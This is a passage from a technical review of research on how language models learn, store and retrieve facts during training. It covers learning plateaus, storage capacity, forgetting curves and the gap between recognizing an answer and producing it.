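Suppose that the model is learning the capitals of France, Spain, Italy and Norway. Each country appears in a quarter of the prompts, and the list of possible answers is so long that the model's initial guesses are negligible. "Capital" appears in every prompt and has an error signal of 1/4 for each of four answers. "France" has a signal of 1/4 for Paris alone. Because *k* and *V* reinforce each other, both grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the length of the token's list of signals:

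$$\text{capital: }\sqrt{4\times\left(\tfrac14\right)^2}=\tfrac12,\qquad \text{France: }\tfrac14.$$

Prompts about all four countries contribute to the growth of the weights for "capital", while only prompts about France contribute to the growth of those for "France". By the time the weights for "capital" have grown 10,000-fold, those for "France" have grown only about 100-fold. If both began at 0.0001, the weights for "capital" are now near 1 and those for "France" are near 0.01.

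The model now gives each capital a probability of about 1/4, whatever the country. The errors for Paris cancel across prompts containing "capital", since Paris is the answer in a quarter of them, but not across prompts containing "France", where Paris is always the answer. Only the weights for individual countries can lower the loss further. These are still close to zero, so the loss stays near ln 4, or 1.39, until they grow.

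Nichani and colleagues prove that such a stage occurs (Theorem 6). At some point in training, the model's predictions get arbitrarily close to the correct distribution of answers for the relation, while all weights for subjects and filler tokens remain tiny. They call this a form of hallucination, because the model gives a plausible answer that doesn't depend on the subject. They prove in a companion theorem that the loss eventually falls to zero.

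The proof requires sufficiently small initial weights, equally common facts, perpendicular embeddings and many filler tokens. It also requires at least $8R\sqrt{2D}$ subjects, where *R* is the number of relations and *D* is the largest number of answers to any one relation. The four countries illustrate the mechanism but are too few for the proof. If subjects do not greatly outnumber relations, the intermediate stage can look different.

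The stage still appears when these conditions are far from met. Nichani and colleagues ran an experiment with four relations, eight answers per relation and only 16 subjects, where the proof would require 128. The loss started at ln 32 (3.47), paused at ln 8 (2.08), and then fell to zero. A head with ordinary softmax attention and random embeddings also learned the relation first. The 8-layer transformers trained on invented biographies had a similar plateau.

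In these equations, with *S* equally common subjects and one relation, each subject's growth rate is about 1/*S*, so the time needed to leave the plateau should grow roughly in proportion to *S*. Zucchet and colleagues measured a similar relationship in the biographies, although their models were far more complicated.

This explanation is more general than the one based on feed-forward layers and attention. A token or pattern that occurs in many training examples gets a consistent correction from all of them, which could happen in almost any network that learns by gradient descent. This may explain why a recurrent network without attention has the same plateau. However, the theorem covers only part of the Madrid example, because its possible answers include no generic word. It explains why a model would favor countries in general before Spain, but not why it would favor "the" before either.

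### How many facts fit

Nichani and colleagues also asked how many facts a network can hold. If the vectors for tokens are exactly perpendicular, a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns can store at most *d* associations. Random vectors allow many more. Suppose the matrix is the sum of *N* pairs. When it receives one of the inputs, the right output gets a score of about 1, and each of the other pairs adds random interference of about 1/*d*. Together they add

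$$\sqrt N\times\frac1d=\frac{\sqrt N}{d},$$

which stays small as long as *N* is well below *d*². Up to logarithmic factors, the number of associations can therefore grow in line with the number of weights, which is also *d*². For *d* = 256, perpendicular vectors allow 256 associations, while random ones allow a number on the order of 65,000 before the logarithmic factors reduce it.

A one-layer transformer can likewise store every fact about *S* subjects and *R* relations if the number of its weights is nearly proportional to *SR*, the number of facts. Nichani and colleagues give two constructions, one that stores the facts in the attention layer and one that stores them in the feed-forward layer. They also prove that no method can store the facts in substantially fewer bits. In their experiments, the number of facts that trained models could store grew linearly with the number of weights.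 For a set of 1,024 facts, a larger attention layer could make up for a smaller feed-forward layer, and vice versa, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the subject and the relation.

Storage capacity therefore doesn't determine where a fact must be stored. This fits the earlier evidence that attention heads store some facts in large models, and it counts against any simple rule that assigns facts to feed-forward layers.

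Packing many facts into overlapping vectors makes training harder, because the interference that is harmless in a finished matrix disturbs the gradients. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, calculated how much harder for a model with random embeddings and a limited number of examples. The model has to find one informative token in a sequence and produce its label. Training consists of three gradient steps: a small one on the value matrix, then a large one on attention and another large one on the value matrix.

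The sizes in this analysis trade off multiplicatively. Larger embeddings can make up for fewer examples, and longer sequences or a larger vocabulary require more of one or the other. For short sequences, the model can reach nearly the best possible storage with nearly the smallest possible number of examples, which is about enough to see every token once. For long sequences, it can't do both at once. A matching lower bound indicates that the trade-off applies to methods that use only gradients from the untrained model, not just to the three-step method.

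This analysis drops two common simplifying assumptions, perpendicular embeddings and unlimited data, but keeps others. A special marker identifies the informative token, as if an earlier layer had already found it, and there is only one relation. Vural and colleagues found similar scaling when they trained a model by ordinary gradient descent until its loss was low, so the result doesn't seem to depend on stopping after three steps.

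### Facts in the embeddings

All these proofs keep the embeddings fixed, and the weights between them have to store each fact as a separate association. Real models also train their embeddings. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue that this allows a different kind of storage.

In this construction, a subject's embedding already contains the answers about that subject. The vector for Madrid would have one part that encodes Spain, for the relation "country", and other parts for its other attributes. The feed-forward layer uses the relation to select the matching part of the vector, and stores nothing about Madrid itself. For *S* subjects and *R* relations, it is enough to have an embedding of $6R\log S+1$ numbers and a feed-forward layer whose width also grows only with *R* log *S*.

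The facts still take up considerable space. Every subject has its own embedding, so the embedding table grows slightly faster than the number of facts, and Ravfogel and colleagues say that the total number of weights is similar to that of the earlier construction. They disagree with the pair-by-pair account about where the facts are stored and what the feed-forward layer does.

Experiments tested the idea on one-layer models with 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. With trained embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to learn all the facts perfectly. With embeddings frozen at random values, 16 relations required at least 512 dimensions. Another test kept the feed-forward layer small and increased the number of subjects. The dimension needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained, and in proportion to the number of subjects when they were frozen.

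The best evidence that the feed-forward layer learns a general way to select an attribute comes from replacing the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, drew a new set of facts and wrote them into the subjects' embeddings. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. A feed-forward layer that had stored the old facts one by one could not have done this.

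When models were too small for the task, 78% to 84% of their errors in the three sizes examined were correct attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if a model had named Madrid's river when asked for its country. Chance would make 0.37% of errors this kind. In the relation-only stage, errors are the opposite, because the model uses the right relation but ignores the subject.

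The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in whether knowing the relation narrows the possible answers. It does in the task of Nichani and colleagues, where each relation has its own answers. In this task, all relations share the same 4,096 possible answers, and each answer is equally likely under every relation, so learning to predict from the relation alone couldn't lower the loss. Whether general predictions come first therefore depends partly on the data. Real facts usually resemble the first task, since a country is rarely the answer to a question about a birth date.

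The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answer from the internal vector at a subject's last token in five language models, the largest with 14 billion weights. On a human-curated set of facts that three of the models knew, the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time at the best layer, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The probes worked considerably better on the middle and later layers than on the input embeddings, so the earlier layers of large models probably assemble much of this structure, as in the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. The probes don't test whether the model selects the answer in the way the theory predicts.

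If models do store facts this way, proofs with fixed embeddings leave out an important part of how recall develops, because training would have to shape a vector for each subject as well as the layers that use it. The geometric theory doesn't yet predict how long that takes or in what order it happens, since its theorems show only that suitable weights exist.

### Learning to use stored facts

Storing a fact and learning to retrieve it can also take very different amounts of training. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (ICML 2026) separates the two by giving a one-layer transformer a feed-forward layer that already contains every fact. The prompt contains two subjects with their answers, then a third subject. Fine-tuning changes only 13 numbers, which control how much attention goes to each position.

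The paper proves that this model can reach at least 99% accuracy with a number of fine-tuning examples that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of facts. In the experiments, eight examples were often enough for high accuracy. The fine-tuning examples don't have to cover every subject again, because the model learns a way of processing the prompt that works for all of them.

It learns an unusual attention pattern in which the subject and answer within each example get equal attention, but one example gets more than the other. Because of how the stored memory combines its inputs, with equal attention to all four words it can't distinguish a prompt that pairs Einstein with Germany and Newton with England from one with the countries swapped. If the first example gets attention $w_1$ per word and the second $w_2$, the correct relation scores higher than one with the two answers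 swapped, by a margin proportional to $(w_1-w_2)^2$.

The proof relies on giving the model the correct relation as an intermediate answer during fine-tuning. Without it, the simplified model can't exceed an accuracy of one third. The proof also assumes that the embeddings are perpendicular and that the facts never change. But the experiments produced a similar attention pattern when the feed-forward layer had learned its facts in ordinary training, when the prompt contained more than two examples, and when fine-tuning wasn't limited to the 13 numbers.

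## Evidence from following facts through training: exposure, forgetting and the form of the question

In a simplified model, researchers can read from the weights which facts the model has stored. With a full-sized language model, they usually have to ask it questions. A wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it stores the fact in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. Several teams have tried to distinguish these cases by following individual facts through training and testing each one in more than one way.

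### Small gains that fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented facts into ordinary pretraining. (Chang, Tu and Bergen, who compared models with n-gram counts, are a different team.) They resumed training from checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, using the original text. At chosen steps, they replaced part of a batch with a short passage about something fictional, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars, so that the model could learn about it only from these insertions.

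Each passage had 15 test sentences (1,800 in total), each ending in a short target phrase. Five repeated a sentence from the passage, five reworded it, and five required the model to combine several sentences. Each passage appeared in training ten times, 100 steps apart, either in identical words or in a new paraphrase each time. In a third condition, the passage appeared only once.

The team measured the logarithm of the target phrase's probability, ℓ, at every step. The gain from one exposure is

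$$\text{gain}=\ell(\text{highest value within 50 steps})-\ell(\text{just before the exposure}).$$

The highest value comes a few steps late because the optimizer spreads each update over several steps.

Each exposure raised the probability almost immediately, and it then fell until the next exposure. The model kept part of each gain, so the gains added up. They were largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined several statements. The larger model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. But the 7-billion-parameter model gained about as much per exposure after 170 billion tokens of pretraining as after 500 billion or 1.5 trillion. Chang, Park and colleagues infer that long pretraining helps because the model is exposed to more facts more often, not because it gets better at learning from each exposure.

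These gains are measured against the target phrase's own earlier probability, not against the probability of wrong answers. Training on passages about Martian politics might make political phrases more likely after any similar sentence. Changing the government's name in the test sentence, like changing Madrid to Lisbon, would show how much of the gain depends on that name.

To measure forgetting, Chang, Park and colleagues calculated *R*, the share of the total gain that remained *t* steps after the peak that followed the last exposure. It fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of time:

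$$R(t_1)-R(t_2)\approx a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

The model therefore loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Because *R* is based on log probability, the probability itself falls as a power of time, which is why the team calls this a power law. A larger *a* means faster forgetting. These are the values for the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens:

| Test sentence | Identical passages | Paraphrased passages |
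|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combines several sentences | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Identical passages produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the two conditions were at a similar level. At the last checkpoint, the advantage of paraphrases in slowing forgetting disappeared for reworded sentences and reversed for combined ones.

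A straight line eventually reaches zero, where the model has lost everything it gained. Chang, Park and colleagues call the time this takes the learnability threshold, and propose that a model will never learn a fact that recurs only at longer intervals, however long training lasts. This would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects, but it depends on extending the line beyond the measurements. The line also has to flatten somewhere, since there is no reason for the probability to keep falling below where it began. If it flattens slightly above zero, the model would still learn rare facts, but very slowly.

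Reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made each exposure more effective but sped up forgetting. The estimated threshold, measured in tokens, became dozens of times shorter, partly because the smaller batch means 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text.

### Gradual learning and the plateau

In the experiments with invented biographies, models learned almost nothing about individuals for a long time and then began to recall many of them. Chang, Park and colleagues saw progress from the first exposure. The choice of measure could make the two patterns look more different than they are. If an answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and each exposure permanently raises its log probability by 0.1, its probability is only about 0.05 after 40 exposures and reaches 0.5 after about 62. A test that counts only top predictions would show the model failing for a long time and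 then succeeding, even though the log probability rose at a constant rate.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss on the biographies was flat too. A more important difference is that the models that learned biographies began with random weights and had to build a recall circuit. The earliest OLMo checkpoint had already processed 170 billion tokens, about 80 times as many as Pythia had when its induction heads appeared, so it very probably had such a circuit. This would also explain why the gain per exposure didn't grow with further pretraining. The only sign of an earlier stage is that the smaller OLMo model learned much less steadily at its first checkpoint than later, which led the team to suggest that a model may need a certain amount of training before it can acquire facts reliably.

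The two results are therefore compatible, though none of these studies has shown the transition from one pattern to the other in ordinary text. Inserting the same fictional passages into Pythia's training data at steps 500, 1,000 and 2,000 would test this directly. If the recall circuit is the obstacle, the first exposures should make the right kind of answer more probable, but barely favor the right answer over others of that kind.

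Differences in training settings can also make these studies disagree. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rewording biographies raised recall from 9.7% to 96.6%, while Chang, Park and colleagues found larger immediate gains from identical passages than from reworded ones. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trace this disagreement to batch size. They continued training OLMo 2 models on new scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports, mixed with general text. In one condition they used only the original document, and in another they cycled through the original and nine paraphrases.

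With 64 sequences per batch, repeating the original helped the 7-billion model for about 20 exposures, after which its results got sharply worse. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40. With 256 sequences per batch, the original alone did nearly as well on questions that required inference. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger batches contain more general text, which limits overfitting to the repeated document and leaves less for paraphrases to prevent. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences and Chang, Park and colleagues used 2,048, so each team's result fits this pattern. (Lee and colleagues describe the second result as degraded learning, which is too strong given that the two conditions ended at a similar level.)

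Batch size is a much less likely explanation for the plateau, because Zucchet and colleagues varied it and still saw their three phases. The experiments on paraphrases lasted only 100 steps and started from models that had finished most or all of their pretraining, so they provide little evidence about how a recall circuit first forms.

### Which facts a model learns

If gains accumulate and fade, a model should learn frequently mentioned facts first. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three finished models on updated Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places and found a strong effect of this kind. Recall improved, at least briefly, for the people and places that are common in pretraining text, but little or not at all for the rare ones, even though the new text covered both.

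A September 2026 study sorts facts in another way. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) followed an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights through 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. They tested it on questions from three benchmarks, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, and counted a fact as learned if the model's top prediction was the first token of an accepted answer. They then gave the same questions to a larger model, the "teacher", and measured how widely it spread its probability at that position:

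$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v.$$

This quantity, the entropy, is zero if one token has all the probability. The teacher only sorted the questions and was not used to train the smaller model.

By the end of pretraining, the smaller model had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth with the lowest teacher entropy and 5% of those in the fifth with the highest. It had also learned the low-entropy facts earlier. An obvious interpretation is that the teacher is unsure about obscure facts and that the smaller model struggles with the same ones. But entropy can also be high when the teacher knows the answer and could begin it in several ways, as two invented distributions show:

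| Teacher's situation | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Can't decide between two countries | Spain 0.5, Portugal 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Knows the country but might begin with an article | Spain 0.5, the 0.5 | 0.69 |

The Madrid prompt is of the second kind. Direct questions allow less of this variation than unfinished sentences do, and the benchmarks accept several versions of an answer. Obscurity is therefore probably the main reason for the difference, but the result doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from phrasing. The smaller model's top-token score also depends on phrasing.

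The three benchmarks also differ greatly in difficulty. After a further stage of ordinary training, the smaller model scored 56.7% on TriviaQA and 8.7% on SimpleQA. If the fifths combine questions from all three benchmarks, the high-entropy group may contain disproportionately many SimpleQA questions, and the comparison would partly be between an easy benchmark and a hard one.

Researchers could separate the two meanings of high entropy by sampling several complete answers from the teacher and checking whether they name the same country. If they do, even if they begin differently, that would indicate differences in wording. If they don't, that would indicate uncertainty about the fact.

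### The same fact in different tasks

A model with one shared store of facts should be able to use a fact in any task it can do. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this on 105 checkpoints of an OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights. They asked about each of 230 facts, 46 for each of five relations, in six ways, with ten wordings for each way.

They dated a fact's arrival in a task to the first checkpoint at which the correct answer had an average probability above 0.6, after adjusting for guessing. They considered the model competent at a task once it could handle a quarter of the facts. The prediction is that a fact *f* should be available in task *t* as soon as the model is competent at *t* and can use *f* in some other task:

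$$E(f,t)\le\max\big(E(f,\text{any other task}),\,E(t)\big),$$

where *E* is the checkpoint at which the fact arrives or the competence begins. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that allowed a test, the fact came later than this or not at all. For a 32-billion model, the figure was 50.3%.

| Task | Model becomes competent | Facts available on time |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a sentence | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
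| Fill in a blank | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Answer an open question | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Choose the right answer | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Choose the wrong answer | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| Judge a statement true or false | after the main pretraining stage | 65.3% |

The figure for continuing a sentence may be low partly because "The capital city of France is" can also continue with a generic word like "a" or "one". The other tasks include instructions to give an answer.

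Different tasks might also need links of different strength. A weak link between France and Paris could be enough to choose Paris from a list but not to produce it, even if both tasks use the same link. Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest something similar. Facts that the model could already produce usually became available in other tasks on time. Facts that it could only pick out in one of the two multiple-choice tasks did so in 3% to 42% of cases, excluding true-or-false judgments.

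The team also found evidence for separate storage in fully trained OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models. For each combination of fact and task, it searched for a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that the model needed only for that combination. In one set of facts about official languages, disabling these parts lowered accuracy on the targeted combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, fell by at most 8%. This is good evidence that different tasks depend on partly different weights. But the search looked specifically for sets with this selective effect, so finding them doesn't rule out other parts that every task uses.

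### Recognizing an answer before producing it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared recognition with production directly. They invented 25 facts in each of six categories, such as medicine and politics, and wrote ten paraphrased sentences for each fact. One fact is that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned eight models on the sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. They did not train the models on the test questions, which required them either to name the cure or to say whether a proposed cure was right.

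All eight models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the right ones. In most of them, the gap between the two abilities closed with further training, but in Phi-4 Mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, it lasted until the end of training. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed.

Guessing gives 50% on the recognition test, which counts correct acceptances and correct rejections equally, and close to 0% on the production test. Recognition scores were well above 50% while production scores were still near zero, so the different chance levels don't fully explain the gap. Recognition may still require much less knowledge than production. A model could reject a wrong cure because that name never appeared with the disease in training, even if it couldn't produce the right name when given only the disease.

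This order differs from the OLMo 3 results, where true-or-false judgments came last, probably because Davidson and colleagues started with pretrained models that could already judge statements and only had to learn the new facts. OLMo 3 had to learn the task as well, and it could continue sentences competently long before it could judge them. The finding that recognition comes first therefore applies to new facts in a capable model. It doesn't show that Pythia could recognize Spain as Madrid's country before it could produce "Spain".

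Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events that few texts cover, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models could neither recognize nor produce the answer. As coverage increased, the models could recognize the answer before they could produce it, and for the best-covered events they did both reliably. This matches the order in the controlled experiment, although nobody outside the companies knows how often each fact appeared in training.

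The kind of text a model learns from can affect the two abilities differently. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues resumed pretraining an OLMo 2 model for 100 steps under its original settings. Besides the original documents and paraphrases, they tried "auxiliary views", which explain the same material in the form of a textbook chapter, a blog post or a set of questions and answers. All conditions had the same number of tokens about each document.

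| Text added | Log probability of the exact answer | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% |
| Original | −10.00 | 37.2% |
| Original and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% |

The model trained only on auxiliary views was the best at choosing answers and the worst of the four trained versions at producing the document's exact phrases. It seems to have learned the content without the wording. Using only the first measure would lead a researcher to the opposite conclusion about which text teaches facts best from using only the second.

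### A stored fact that another wording doesn't reach

In these studies, learning a fact and learning to answer a particular kind of question happen together, at least in part. To separate them, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a 410-million-weight Pythia model in two stages. In the first stage, both copies learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B", while the other saw each fact in five forms, including a question and a short label, "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies received identical training on plain statements about 1,000 new countries. The table shows how often each copy then produced the right capital for a new country.

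| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well, so the differences in the lower rows come from what they had learned before they encountered those countries. The first copy remained at zero on the prompt with the dash even after four times as much training in the second stage. The benefit of the first stage seems to come mostly from learning how to respond to a form of words, because it remained large when that stage taught wrong capitals (63.9% on the prompt with the dash) or currencies instead of capitals (90.0%). The benefit was also narrow. The prompt with the dash is almost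 the same as a form from the first stage, and "X's capital is" remained difficult for both copies.

The copy trained only on statements was more accurate when more of the last words before the answer matched the training sentence. Across 16 prompts, accuracy was 2% with one matching word, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Recall in this model therefore depends on the country but also, like a distributional association, on the last few words.

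Jang and colleagues then took the prompt with the dash and replaced its internal vector at the last position, just before the answer, with the vector from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. A random vector of the same size had no effect, and neither did replacing the vector at the country's name. The new vector might have contained the capital itself, since it came from a prompt about the same country. As a control, the team used a single direction, the average difference between the vectors that the two wordings produce. When they derived this direction from facts about birth years and added it to prompts about capitals, accuracy reached 91.0%. A direction derived from birth years can't contain the capitals, so they must already have been in the weights.

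The vector at this position also matters during training. The team shifted it during the second stage, still training only on plain statements, and removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%.

This makes early checkpoints harder to interpret. Comparing "Spain" with other countries removes the influence of "the", but a model that knows Madrid's country might still fail that comparison when the prompt is worded a particular way. When Jang and colleagues ranked the right capital against 2,000 others, the copy trained only on statements still fell far behind on the prompt with the dash. The problem is probably less severe in ordinary pretraining, where a well-known city appears in many different sentences, but it could be considerable for a fact that the training text always states in the same way.

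### Training that takes an answer away

Further training can also make a model stop giving an answer that it used to give. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, studied what happens when a model learns to answer questions using facts it barely knows. Their explanation involves two sources of support for an answer. The subject supports the right answer, more strongly if the fact was common in pretraining. The words of the question support whatever answer is usual for that relation, such as "actor" for a person's occupation. ("Actor" is a generic answer in the sense of being right for many people, unlike "the", which isn't an answer at all.)

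Attention determines how much each source counts. In this invented example, the question words give "actor" a score of 3, and the subject gives the right answer a score of 10 for a famous person and 4 for an obscure one. Each score is multiplied by the share of attention its source receives.

| Attention to the subject | Right answer, famous person | Right answer, obscure person | "Actor" |
|---|---|---|---|
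| 50% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

When the model attends less to the subject, it calls the obscure person an actor, even though the link from that person to the right occupation hasn't changed. Ghosal and colleagues prove for a one-layer transformer that fine-tuning on weakly stored facts reduces attention to the subject. If the subject helps little in predicting the answer, the gradient shifts attention to the question words, and this affects every subject in questions about that relation. Fine-tuning on well-stored facts increases attention to the subject.

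To test this in Llama-7B, the team chose questions whose answers were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor" and divided them into those about popular subjects and those about obscure ones. The two training sets therefore had the same relations and answers. On new questions with other answers, the model trained on popular subjects was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 37.4% for the model trained on obscure ones. The first model also attended more to the subject's name. The benefit was greatest for the less popular subjects in the test, as the example would suggest.

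This supports the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that the lost answers were still in the weights, because the team measured attention and didn't restore it to see whether the answers returned. Llama-7B may also never have learned some of the obscure facts, in which case training on them rewarded guessing.

In the fine-tuning experiments on invented people, by contrast, attention hardly changed, and the damage seemed to be in the stored associations. Those models learned new names in the same kind of sentence, whereas Ghosal and colleagues taught a new question format. The same drop in accuracy can evidently have different causes.

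Forgetting also affects recognition and production unequally. When Davidson and colleagues continued training their models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and leveled off higher. When they instead taught the models a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both as correct.

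Mousavi and colleagues found a particularly clear case of recall falling without loss rising. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on the main Wikipedia pages of their 100 people and places for 100 passes. They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Perplexity fell steadily and then leveled off, but recall peaked between the third and fifth pass, then collapsed and stayed low. In shorter runs, the study's 7-billion and 8-billion-weight models also gained and lost facts from one pass to the next while their perplexity improved.

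The model may still have stored the facts. Its accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions dropped sharply within the first five to ten passes and didn't recover, so it was probably losing some of its general ability to answer questions. A model that can continue the pages in their original wording would be expected to have low perplexity, but the tests asked for the information in a different form. A prompt that copied the start of a Wikipedia sentence and stopped just before the answer would help show whether the fact was still there.

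### Telling an unlearned fact from an unproduced one

The best evidence that a model has stored a fact is that it gives the right answer after a change to the prompt or the network that adds no information about the fact. The direction taken from birth years meets this standard, as does the ending "in the country of" for Madrid, provided the model gives other countries for other cities. Recognition is weaker evidence because the test supplies the answer, and the model needs only enough knowledge to tell it from the alternative. A rise in log probability after an exposure can reveal an even weaker trace, long before the model recognizes or produces the answer, but it must be compared with results for other subjects.

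Showing that a model has not learned a fact is harder. Researchers can be sure only when the fact is invented and has not yet appeared in the model's training data. The OLMo 2 model may have stored some of the 95% of high-entropy facts that it failed to produce. The Llama model's recall may have collapsed because it lost the facts, lost access to them, or both.

When an early Pythia checkpoint answers "the" to the Madrid prompt, researchers should therefore make the comparisons with other countries and cities in several wordings. If every wording fails, they could find cities whose countries the checkpoint does produce, derive a direction from those prompts, and add it to the Madrid prompt. If that also failed, it would be much more likely, though not certain, that the model had not yet learned where Madrid is.
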